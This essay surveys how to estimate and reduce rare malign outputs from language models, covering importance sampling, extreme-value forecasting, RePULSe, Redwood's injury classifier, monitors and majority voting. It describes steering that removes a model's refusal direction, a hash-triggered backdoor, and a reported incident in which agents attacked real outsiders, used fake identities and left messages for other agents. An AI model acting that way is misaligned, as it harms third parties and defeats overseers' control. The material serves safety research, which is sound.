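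With real text the saving is much smaller, because small differences in token probability multiply over many tokens. If the proposal makes every token of a 200-token response 5% more likely than the tested model does, the response's weight is about 1/17,000. Another response might have a weight close to 1, and the estimate would depend mostly on whether that response was sampled.

Angell and colleagues built their proposals with activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs. They compared the model's average signals on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The difference is a direction associated with refusing, and partly removing that direction makes the model refuse less. Removing more of it produces more harmful responses but takes the proposal further from the original model, so the weights become more uneven.

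To keep the weights under control, they could blend the steered model's token probabilities with the original model's, or let the steered model write only the first few tokens before the original took over. Switching can work because a model that has begun by agreeing often continues without further steering. After the switch, the proposal and the original model give each token the same probability, so only the opening tokens affect the weight. They used 10% of the requests to choose the settings, aiming to make the proposal as likely as possible to write the harmful responses that the original model would write.

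Their estimates from 1,000 draws from the proposal generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct draws. Overall, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. They could estimate harm probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 draws from the proposal, whereas 500 direct draws would have only a 5% chance of producing a harmful response at that rate.

This check mostly covers harm probabilities above 1 in 10,000, because Angell and colleagues left out requests for which the 10,000 direct draws had produced nothing harmful. Some of their estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4. Nobody has checked estimates that small by direct counting, and they could be badly wrong.

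The main danger is missing a kind of failure that the proposal rarely produces. Suppose the model in the example can also give a third harmful answer, C, with probability 0.0001, but the proposal gives it only once in a million draws. The true probability of harm is now 2 in 10,000. With 1,000 draws from the proposal, there is a 99.9% chance that C never appears, in which case the estimate is near 1 in 10,000, half the true value. In the remaining 0.1% of cases, C appears with a weight of 100 and the estimate jumps to about 0.1. The estimate is still correct on average, but almost every tester would get a number that is too low, and nothing in the sample would reveal the error.

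A proposal model steered to refuse less often will readily produce the answers that refusal would have blocked, but there is little reason to think it will also plant back doors in programs that nobody would refuse to write. To estimate the rate of back doors, a tester would need a proposal model that plants them often, in the same ways the tested model would, and a judge that recognises them. Steering also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use the method in this form on closed models.

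### When only the inputs are random

With greedy decoding, only the input is random, so a tester may want to know how often a random input leads to a malign output.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied rare outputs in very small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, with one, two or four layers. They fed in random strings, such as English words or fragments of computer code with every token drawn independently, and measured how often the model's top choice for the next token was a particular token. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each combination of model and input type to find the true frequencies. Then they selected tokens that came up between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model to estimate how often each token came up.

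They compared importance sampling, which favours input strings that push the model toward the target token, with activation extrapolation, which doesn't have to find any input that triggers the output. One version of activation extrapolation records the model's final internal state on each of the 65,536 inputs, splits every state into two uncorrelated parts, and combines each first part with each second part. This produces about 4.3 billion artificial states, and the estimated probability is the share of them that would lead to the target token.

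For example, suppose the rare token needs both parts of the state to be unusually large, and each is large on one input in 1,000. If the parts are independent, both are large on one input in a million, so the sample will probably contain no such case. But it will contain about 65 inputs with a large first part and 65 with a large second part. Combining these gives about 4,300 pairs with both parts large, out of 4.3 billion pairs in total, so the estimate is correctly one in a million. If the two parts tend to be large together, the estimate will be too low.

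Importance sampling and extrapolation both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, which may be hopeless for the rarest failures. Training against those inputs is also little more than ordinary adversarial training, in which developers search for bad inputs and train on them.

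The Alignment Research Center, where both of them worked, had a more ambitious version of this idea. It starts with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over inputs, calculates how the network's first layer would change it, replaces the result with the closest Gaussian, and repeats this for every layer. The last distribution gives the probability of catastrophe without the need to find a catastrophic input. But a Gaussian chosen for its overall fit may fit the tail badly. In the center's example, a "lethality" feature could be very informative about catastrophes but almost useless for describing typical behaviour, so the Gaussian may leave it out. The center wrote that its experiments had not yet surpassed importance sampling. It also did not know how to build the catastrophe detector that the approach assumes.

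The Alignment Research Center's research has since moved toward theory. *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out its conjecture that, for any network, there is an explanation of the network's structure from which an algorithm can estimate the average output at least as well as random sampling can in the same time. The center hopes such algorithms would do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, and we know from the network's structure that they are independent. About three million samples in total are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately, and multiplying them gives $10^{-18}$, whereas estimating the catastrophe's probability by direct sampling would take about $10^{18}$ samples.

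The conjecture now has some support in a simple case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) tested networks with four hidden layers of 256 units and random weights. Its method goes beyond the Gaussian one by also tracking how far each layer's activity departs from a bell curve, and it draws no samples. In some cases it beat sampling by a factor of more than 100. This is an advance on the center's earlier results, but it concerns the average output of untrained networks. The probability of a rare failure in a trained language model is much harder to estimate, and importance sampling is still the method with demonstrated results there.

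### Extrapolating from the worst inputs

A developer who can test only 1,000 requests may still want to know about the worst of 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured a probability of failure for each test request and extrapolated from the highest ones. Let $r_n$ be the level that only one request in $n$ exceeds. They assume that for large $n$

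$$-\log r_n = C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are positive constants that they fit to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

Suppose a test of 1,000 requests shows that one request in 100 has a harm probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 above $10^{-4}$. Going from one in 100 to one in 1,000 multiplies the exponent by two thirds, from $-6$ to $-4$. Under the formula, every further factor of ten does the same. One request in 10,000 should then have a harm probability above $10^{-2.67}$, or about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 should be above about 1.7%, even though none of the 1,000 test requests came near that level.

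The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern, for a transformed version of the probabilities.

They tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both models from before safety training. Drawing thousands of responses to every request would have taken too much computation, so they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model. From tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts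 were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000.

The average error was much larger, about a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the forecasts that missed were off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Many of those misses may concern probabilities too small to matter, because the average error in the probabilities themselves was below 0.02. About a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous kind of error. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the test requests instead of only the riskiest, underestimated it 72% of the time.

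Jones and colleagues also forecast something closer to malign behaviour. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts, the instructions a company uses to set a model up for a particular job. One answer to each question would have the model seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability for the bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect what it does in open-ended situations.

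The method depends on the riskiest requests in the test being milder versions of the ones that will cause harm later. It would work well for a model whose probability of harm rises smoothly as requests get worse. But suppose a model is safe except on one odd phrase, which appears once in a million requests and always makes it fail. A test of 1,000 requests will almost certainly not include the phrase, so a formula fitted to the ten riskiest can't predict the failure. Jones and colleagues also didn't test whether the method still works when the kinds of request in use differ from those in the test, and they never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000.

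Angell and colleagues later used their own estimates of the chance of any harmful response, instead of the chance of a fixed harmful sentence. They took 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases as a test set and predicted the worst cases among the rest. If a share $s$ of the test requests have a harm probability above some threshold, the chance that at least one of $n$ new requests also exceeds it is $1-(1-s)^n$. If $s$ is 1%, the chance is 63% for 100 new requests. The predictions were accurate, but from their description, the researchers seem to have split the paraphrases individually. If so, nearly every "new" request had close variants in the test set.

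### Agents on long tasks

The best recent evidence on the most capable models comes from an accident. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven frontier models could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that in 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the runs.

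Such actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8%, which is not rare. AISI counted 19 separate actions, of which 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 therefore took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs combined, which by the $3/N$ rule shows only that their combined rate is below about 7%.

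Even these percentages assume that the runs were independent, which they were not. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained line of activity by one agent.

The test conditions also made such behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. Some agents went out of bounds even with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt can't fully explain the behaviour. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour would be elsewhere, or how far the agents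 believed they were in a fictional scenario.

Even with those reservations, these actions are closer to malign outputs than anything in the chatbot studies. Nobody had asked the agents for deception, and they used it competently to finish the task. AISI noticed only because its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. It then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert readers, and a less thorough review might have found fewer cases.

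The 8% is a rate per run, and each run contains many steps. The incident report doesn't give the number of steps per run, but if the runs averaged 1,000, the 19 bad actions would come to about one in every 6,400 steps. The actions were clustered, though. An agent would have taken a first bad action only about once in 12,000 steps, and its next steps were then far more likely to be bad.

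## How small must the chance be at each step, and can training make it so?

Suppose a system takes $T$ steps, and each yields a malign output with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. It gets through one step safely with probability $1-\varepsilon$, through two with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2$, and through all of them with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. The chance of at least one malign output is therefore

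$$P = 1-(1-\varepsilon)^T \approx \varepsilon T \quad \text{when } \varepsilon T \text{ is small.}$$

For two steps the exact value is $2\varepsilon - \varepsilon^2$. Subtracting $\varepsilon^2$ corrects for counting twice the case where both steps fail, and it hardly matters when $\varepsilon$ is small.

If an operator wants to run a system for a million steps and accepts a 1% chance of any malign output over the whole run, $\varepsilon$ can be at most about 1% divided by a million, or 1 in 100 million.

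| Failure probability per step | Average malign outputs in a million steps | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | practically 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% |

At 1 in 10,000, the chance of getting through the million steps without a malign output is about 4 in $10^{44}$.

The last row of the table holds even if the failures are not independent. The chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, so a million steps at 1 in 100 million each carry a total risk of at most 1%. The first row needs independence, or something close to it. If the 1 in 10,000 is instead the chance that training produces a model that is malign at every step, a company that trains one model has a 99.99% chance of never seeing a malign output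 and a 0.01% chance of getting a million of them.

### What the target depends on

Many of an agent's steps can't do lasting damage. An agent that maintains a website might take a million steps, of which only 1,000 could do something irreversible, such as deleting the backups or sending out customers' data. If the operator cares only about those 1,000, the failure probability at each of them can be as high as 1 in 100,000 for the same 1% risk.

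The operator then needs to know the failure probability on those 1,000 steps. The average over all steps is a poor guide to it if the model misbehaves on purpose. If all its malign outputs fall on the dangerous steps, an overall average of 1 in 10 million means 1 in 10,000 on each dangerous step.

The target for $\varepsilon$ is also less strict if something stops malign outputs before they take effect. With a monitor that catches 99% of them, $\varepsilon$ can rise to about 1 in a million. But the monitor has to catch 99% of malign outputs in particular, which are harder to spot than clumsy errors.

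One malign step can also corrupt later ones, as when an agent writes a false instruction into its own notes and reads it again at every later step. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 100 million and one malign step makes all the following steps malign. The chance of any malign output in a million steps is still 1%. But a run that goes wrong does so on average at the halfway point, with 500,000 steps to go, so the average number of malign outputs per run rises from 0.01 to about 5,000. This increase matters a great deal if each malign output does a little harm, but not if a single one is already a disaster.

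Restarting the agent from a clean state every 1,000 steps would reduce the average to about 5. This works only if nothing from the old state survives the restart. In the AI Security Institute's tests, one agent left messages online for others, and those messages would have survived a restart.

### Low stakes and catastrophes

In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. For example, a model that approves refunds of up to $10 and wrongly approves one in every 10,000 requests would cost the company at most $1,000 over a million requests. The company can retrain the model once the pattern shows up, so it doesn't need a failure probability as low as 1 in 100 million.

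He also gives a formal version. Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can cost if the system behaves well afterwards. Let $k$ be the delay, in steps, before the data from one decision can influence the model. The goal is to keep the total loss over $T$ steps, compared with an aligned model, to the order of

$$\rho\, k \sqrt{T}.$$

With $\rho$ at $10, a delay $k$ of 10 steps and a run $T$ of a million steps, the bound is about $100,000, or 10 cents a step, if we ignore the constant factor. Over 100 million steps it is $1 million, or 1 cent a step, so the bound on the average loss shrinks as the run gets longer. The total loss can never exceed $\rho T$, so the bound is useful only if $k$ is well below $\sqrt{T}$. With a delay of 1,000 steps and a run of a million, the bound and $\rho T$ are both $10 million.

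Christiano argues that training could meet this goal. He values each decision by assuming that the system is aligned at every later step, so the total loss is the sum of the losses at each step, and training on a good enough measure of those losses reduces them. A standard theorem gives a bound of this form for convex problems, where every downhill path leads to the best solution. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, but he argues informally that something similar should hold, provided that training finds an aligned model about as easily as a misaligned one.

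The low-stakes setting assumes that AI systems cannot corrupt the training process quickly or seize resources from people, which excludes the worst cases. Christiano thinks low-stakes situations can still be dangerous, because things might deteriorate through thousands of small changes that nobody understands.

If one step can do irreparable damage, $\rho$ is enormous and retraining comes too late. In *Learning with catastrophes*, Christiano (2016) considers such failures, which must not happen even once. He assumes that during training an overseer can examine any record of observations and actions and decide whether it is catastrophic. The overseer can judge invented situations as well as real ones, so training can begin before the system has acted in the world. In real use there is no time to ask the overseer, and a single catastrophic record counts as complete failure.

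With unlimited access to the overseer, a developer could solve the problem by running the system in every possible environment before each real task. Whenever the system produced a catastrophe, the developer would add the record to the training data with a penalty and start again. A competent learner would need only a limited number of these corrections. But the number of possible environments grows exponentially with the length of the task, so nobody can run through them all.

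Christiano's practical substitute is adversarial training. A second AI system, the adversary, plays the part of the environment and earns a reward whenever it provokes a catastrophe. Before each real task, the two systems play repeated games until the adversary has failed $N$ times in a row. Whenever the adversary wins, the first system trains on the record of that game. Christiano saw serious problems with this approach and did not think it could work on its own.

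His model also assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophe, whatever the environment does. A reader pointed out that this is a strong assumption. If the overseer judged only by outcomes, an environment could produce a disaster regardless of what the system did, and every policy would fail. The overseer therefore has to judge whether the system's decision was bad.

An adversary of this kind searches for inputs that cause bad outputs, but does little to find bad outputs that occur by chance. If a system has a 1 in 100 million chance of a catastrophe on every input, the adversary would have to play about 100 million games to see one, even with the best choice of input.

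### Does the risk stay constant during a task?

The accumulation formula treats every step as equally risky. The best data on this come from ordinary task failures, which METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures with "time horizons". A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple model explains the results on METR's research-engineering tasks. The agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would take. Its success rate on a task of length $t$ is then

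$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

where $h$ is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Ord suggests that longer tasks consist of more subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. This is the accumulation formula again, with minutes in place of steps.

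Under this model, the length of task an agent can complete falls sharply as the required reliability rises. The 80% horizon is $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or about 0.32, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is only 0.0145 of it. To complete 16-hour tasks 99% of the time, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 1,100 hours.

Ord later changed his mind, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate probably falls systematically during a task. If so, agents do worse than the half-life model predicts on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon, and better on longer ones.

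METR's May 2026 figures for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview fit the revised view. The model's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes and its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, so the ratio is at most 0.19. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would have been more than 5 hours. This is weak evidence, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

To see how much the difference could matter, we can raise $t/h$ in the formula to a power below 1, a standard way to describe a falling failure rate. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, a power of about 0.69 fits both figures. The agent then fails 3% of ten-minute tasks, compared with 0.7% under a constant rate, and completes 3% of 160-hour tasks, compared with 0.1%. So an operator who extrapolated the failure rate on short tasks to long ones would be too pessimistic.

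The failure rate can fall over time even if agents don't become more careful as they go. Perhaps some tasks are hopeless for them and others are easy. Agents would then fail the hopeless tasks early, so the agents still running after several hours would mostly be working on easy ones.

All of these are failures to complete a task, and nearly all are presumably benign, so they don't directly measure how often or when an agent acts malignly. The rate of malign acts might well rise during a long task, as the agent gains access to more systems and has more opportunities. It may rise steeply after a first malign act, as it seems to have done in the AI Security Institute's runs.

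### What ordinary training never samples

Developers train most chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes outputs, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms, the average change to the model's parameters is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[(R(y)-b)\,\nabla \log p(y)\big].$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability that the model writes output $y$, $R(y)$ is its reward and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward of the other outputs for the same prompt. The gradient $\nabla \log p(y)$ is the change in parameters that most increases the output's log probability. Training makes outputs that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely.

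The algorithm estimates this average from the outputs that the model happens to write. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that training directly lowers the probability of a bad output only if the model writes it. Otherwise the probability can fall only indirectly, because other outputs become more likely and all the probabilities must sum to one, or because the model has learned to avoid similar outputs.

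A toy case shows how quickly the direct signal fades. Suppose there are two possible answers, a good one with reward 1 and a malign one with reward 0, and the malign one has probability $p$. Training adjusts a single number, the log odds of the malign answer. On average, each update lowers it by $\eta\,p(1-p)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. When $p$ is small, this reduces $p$ itself by about $\eta p^2$, which is the same as adding $\eta$ to $1/p$. After $n$ updates,

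$$\frac{1}{p_n} \approx \frac{1}{p_0} + \eta n.$$

With $\eta = 1$, reducing the chance of a malign output at each step from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 takes about 10,000 updates, and reducing it to 1 in 100 million takes about 100 million. Each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as many updates as the previous one.

In practice, the training signal also comes in rare, abrupt updates. If the baseline is the average reward of the other answers, a batch in which every answer is good produces no update. At $p$ = 1 in 100 million and 1,000 answers per batch, a malign answer appears about once in 100,000 batches.

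A real network has billions of parameters, and what it learns from one output carries over to similar ones, which can make training far more effective than the toy case suggests. A model that has learned not to write phishing emails will probably also avoid some that it has never written. But nobody can count on this for a malign output unlike anything the model wrote in training.

### An overseer who errs once in a hundred times

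Christiano argued in 2016 that using reinforcement learning to push $\varepsilon$ down to 1 in 100 million does not require an equally reliable overseer (the person or program giving the rewards). If the overseer fails 1% of the time, the expected reward changes by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system should still avoid highly undesirable actions.

Suppose that in the bad 1% of cases the overseer gives the worst possible score to good actions and the best possible score to malign ones. A good action worth 1 then earns 0.99 on average, and a malign action worth 0 earns 0.01, so the system still has a strong incentive to choose the good action. The errors can change which of two actions scores higher only if their true values differ by about 0.01 or less. By contrast, if a system is trained to imitate the overseer and does so perfectly, it will act badly 1% of the time if the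 overseer does.

The argument covers only random errors. If the overseer's 1% of errors all come from one kind of back door that it always overlooks, that kind earns a full reward every time and training encourages it. The distinction between bad draws and bad inputs therefore applies to the overseer as well as the model.

Christiano also noted that training may never reach the best policy exactly, which leaves some appreciable chance of a bad decision. In the toy case, the best policy gives the malign answer a probability of zero. The overseer's errors barely slow the approach to that policy, since they reduce the difference in reward only from 1 to 0.98. Training falls short of it because the malign answers become too rare to learn from.

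### Training on bad outputs before they occur

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, called RePULSe, makes the bad outputs common again during training. It uses a second language model, the proposal, whose job is to write the outputs that the main model should avoid. (The same idea underlies importance sampling as a way to measure rare failures.) The proposal aims at a target distribution,

$$\sigma(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{-\beta R(y)},$$

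which favours outputs with a low reward but still gives more weight to those the main model is relatively likely to write. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly it favours low rewards. In the toy case with $\beta = 20$, a malign answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the main model makes up more than 99.99% of the target. At 1 in 100 million, it still makes up 83%.

For each prompt, training goes through four steps:

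1. The proposal writes several outputs.
2. The algorithm uses them to move the proposal closer to the target. The training objective penalises it heavily for missing some kind of bad output, so that it learns to produce many different kinds.
3. The algorithm weights each output by how much likelier it is under the target than under the proposal, and calculates how to make the weighted outputs less likely under the main model.
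4. The main model writes outputs of its own, from which the algorithm calculates an ordinary reinforcement learning update.

The main model then changes in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[(R(y)-b)\nabla\log p(y)\big] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \sigma}\big[\nabla\log p(y)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much weight suppression gets. Values between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked best. Higher values damaged the model's ordinary performance too much, and lower ones did too little against bad outputs.

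In the toy case, each update's added term lowers the log odds of the malign answer by about $\alpha$ times that answer's share of the target. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 20$, reducing the answer's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million takes fewer than 100 updates instead of 100 million. Beyond that point the share drops, reaching about a third at 1 in a billion, so suppressing still rarer answers at the same speed would require a larger $\beta$. This assumes the proposal matches the target perfectly, which no real proposal does.

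Zhao and colleagues first tested the method on DistilGPT2, a small, old language model, with the single prompt "This man is a" and answers of at most two tokens. The reward came from a program that rates text for toxicity, and an answer was bad if it contained a word from a fixed list, mostly swear words. Because the answers were so short, they could calculate the exact probability of a bad one. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first, then barely at all. RePULSe kept reducing it and ended at a much lower level, with almost the same average reward. The trained model typically completed the sentence with phrases like "contributor contributor", so in this test a high reward did not mean a good answer.

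In two more realistic experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained chat models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The models' answers were limited to 20 and 100 tokens respectively. Both were trained on 20,000 prompts, some harmless and some designed to provoke harm. An answer counted as bad if its reward fell below a threshold set low enough that most answers under it were egregious. The reward also included a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which keeps the text fluent but forces a trade-off between average performance and the rate of bad outputs.

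RePULSe improved that trade-off in both experiments, at least where bad outputs were already rare. It made half as many updates to the main model, because Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of samples and RePULSe uses half of its samples on the proposal. A variant that used the main model's own outputs instead of a separate proposal did less well. Zhao and colleagues had expected this, since a model that has learned to avoid bad outputs rarely produces any.

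They also attacked the trained models with an algorithm that searches for a ten-token string to add to a request. They tried this on ten requests and counted an attack as successful if any of 1,000 answers to the request was bad. The attacks appeared to succeed less often against models trained with RePULSe, although ten hand-picked requests are a small sample.

The failure rates in these experiments were far above 1 in 100 million. Bad outputs made up very roughly 1 in 10,000 answers for the smaller model and 3 in 1,000 for the larger one. Each test used at most 50,000 answers per trained model. By the $3/N$ rule, finding no bad outputs in 50,000 answers would only show that the rate is below 6 in 100,000.

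It's also unclear whether the method would work on a model that is already very safe. Zhao and colleagues expect the proposal to have more trouble with such a model, which produces few bad outputs for it to learn from. When they allowed the model to move further from its starting point, which made training take longer to settle, RePULSe lost to ordinary methods that got twice as many updates. They believe RePULSe would win again with enough training, but they lacked the computing power to check.

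RePULSe has a further difficulty with malign outputs, because it suppresses whatever the reward model scores poorly. A hidden back door in a program that otherwise works well would earn a high reward, so the proposal model would not be trained to produce it, and the ordinary part of the training would make it more likely. The proposal model is also deliberately trained to be harmful, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable one could do serious damage if someone stole or leaked it.

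### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood Research tried to reach very high reliability by searching for bad inputs. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used an artificial task as a stand-in for avoiding catastrophes. A language model reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes the next one, which must not introduce an injury to any character. Without changing this model, they trained a second one, a classifier with 304 million parameters, to reject sentences that introduced an injury. The language model generates new sentences until the classifier accepts one.

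Ziegler and colleagues trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 examples that people had labelled, then attacked it in three rounds, retraining after each. In the first round, contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand to fool the classifier. In the second, OpenAI's GPT-3 paraphrased successful attacks, which added 12,514 examples. In the third, contractors wrote 4,904 more with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. Each time, the team removed an equal number of ordinary examples to make the comparison fair.

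The classifier rejected any sentence whose score for injury exceeded about 0.2%, a threshold so strict that it also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. The filtering hardly affected the quality of the stories. Raters who compared filtered with unfiltered sentences preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

On 100,033 new snippets, 2,447 of them injurious, the baseline classifier and the one that had been through all three rounds of adversarial training each missed two injuries. The strict threshold therefore cut the rate of injuries from 1 in 41 snippets to about 1 in 50,000, and adversarial training made no measurable difference. With only two misses, the true rate could be between about 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 400,000. A system that failed once in 50,000 steps would fail about 20 times in a million, and its failure rate would have to fall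 by a factor of 2,000 to meet the 1% target.

Adversarial training made deliberate attacks harder. With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to fool the baseline classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. Even so, anyone willing to spend an hour could still fool the final classifier. On ordinary text, by contrast, someone would have had to read about 50,000 snippets to find one miss.

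The attacks that still worked had become less blatant. In the worst of ten sampled attacks on the baseline, someone tells a character who insists she is fine that her injured hand was "your only one". The worst attack on the final classifier was a scene in the afterlife where a woman sees her father smiling at her, which implies he has died too. Some of this improvement reflects the contractors' habits. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they still got plain descriptions of injuries past the final classifier.

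Ziegler said in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that the results were "a little bit disappointing" because the team had hoped for many more nines of reliability. He linked the two tests to two ways a deceptive model might fail. It could wait for a situation that clearly differs from training, which deliberate attacks try to imitate. Or it could fail at random, too rarely to show up in training, and only the failure rate on ordinary inputs would reflect that. Adversarial training improved robustness to deliberate attacks but did not change the failure rate on ordinary inputs.

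The classifier was small, and Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to do substantially better. But a larger model would not help with every kind of bad input. In Filan's example, a model misbehaves only when the hash of its input, a kind of digital fingerprint, begins with a long row of zeros. Even an attacker who knows about this trigger can do no better than try inputs one after another. If the trigger is 30 binary zeros, about one input in a billion sets it off. Human contractors would almost certainly never find one, but a chatbot that receives billions of requests a day would receive several.

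## How much does voting among several samples help with one decision?

Training the per-step failure probability ε down to 1 in 100 million is hard because the failures become too rare to learn from. An operator can instead keep a model that fails once in 10,000 steps, draw several outputs for each decision and follow the majority. If the failures are independent, three outputs bring the failure probability close to the target and five bring it far below.

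### Two out of three

Suppose a model answers payment requests with "approve" or "reject", and a malign answer approves a theft. The operator draws three answers and does what at least two of them recommend. Each answer is malign with probability ε, independently of the others. Exactly two malign answers can occur in three ways, each with probability $\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon)$, and three malign answers occur with probability $\varepsilon^3$. The majority is therefore malign with probability

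$$3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon^3 = 3\varepsilon^2-2\varepsilon^3.$$

With ε at 1 in 10,000, this is about 3 in 100 million. Five voters fail only if at least three are malign. There are ten ways to choose three voters out of five, so the probability of failure is about $10\varepsilon^3$, or 1 in 100 billion.

Both figures assume that the voters fail independently. If a shared cause makes every answer malign in one decision per million, three voters fail more than 30 times as often as the formula predicts, and five voters about 100,000 times as often.

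*The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) derives the formula for computers with three copies of each part, and states the assumption that the copies fail independently. It gives the probability that a majority of the copies work as $3R^2-2R^3$, where $R$ is the probability that each one works. The formula for failure has the same form because a majority vote treats working and failing alike. Voting therefore lowers reliability when each copy fails more than half the time. For example, a computer with a 37% chance of finishing a mission has only a 31% chance if three copies of it vote on the result.

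The formula also assumes that the votes are combined without error. A few lines of reliable code can count "approve" and "reject" votes. But if a language model has to judge which of three long answers agree, and its mistakes let a malign one through once in a million decisions, the system will fail at least that often, however good the voters are.

With three answers, the operator could also abstain unless all three agree. A malign approval then needs three malign answers, which has a probability of $\varepsilon^3$, or 1 in a trillion. But a single bad answer can then delay a good payment. If each answer wrongly rejects a good payment once in 10,000 times, about 3 in 10,000 good payments will wait for a human.

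### Averaging over inputs

Three samples from a model on the same input $x$ are independent if each draw uses fresh random numbers. Each is malign with probability $\theta(x)$, so the majority is malign with probability $3\theta(x)^2-2\theta(x)^3$. The overall failure rate is the average of this probability over all inputs, which can be very different from the result of putting ε, the average of $\theta(x)$, into the formula.

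Every model in this table has the same ε of 1 in 10,000, and the numbers are expected failures in 100 million decisions.

| How the failures are spread | One sample | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% chance on every input | 10,000 | 3 | 0.001 |
| 1% chance on 1 input in 100 | 10,000 | 298 | 10 |
| 10% chance on 1 input in 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,800 | 856 |
| 50% chance on 1 input in 5,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
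| 90% chance on 1 input in 9,000 | 10,000 | 10,800 | 11,016 |

Voting helps greatly in the first row and does slight harm in the last. Angell and colleagues tested an intermediate case, a paraphrase that Phi-4 answered harmfully with probability 0.19. A majority vote among three samples would reduce that probability to about 0.095. If this paraphrase accounts for nearly all of the request's risk, voting only halves the average probability of a harmful answer across the request's wordings.

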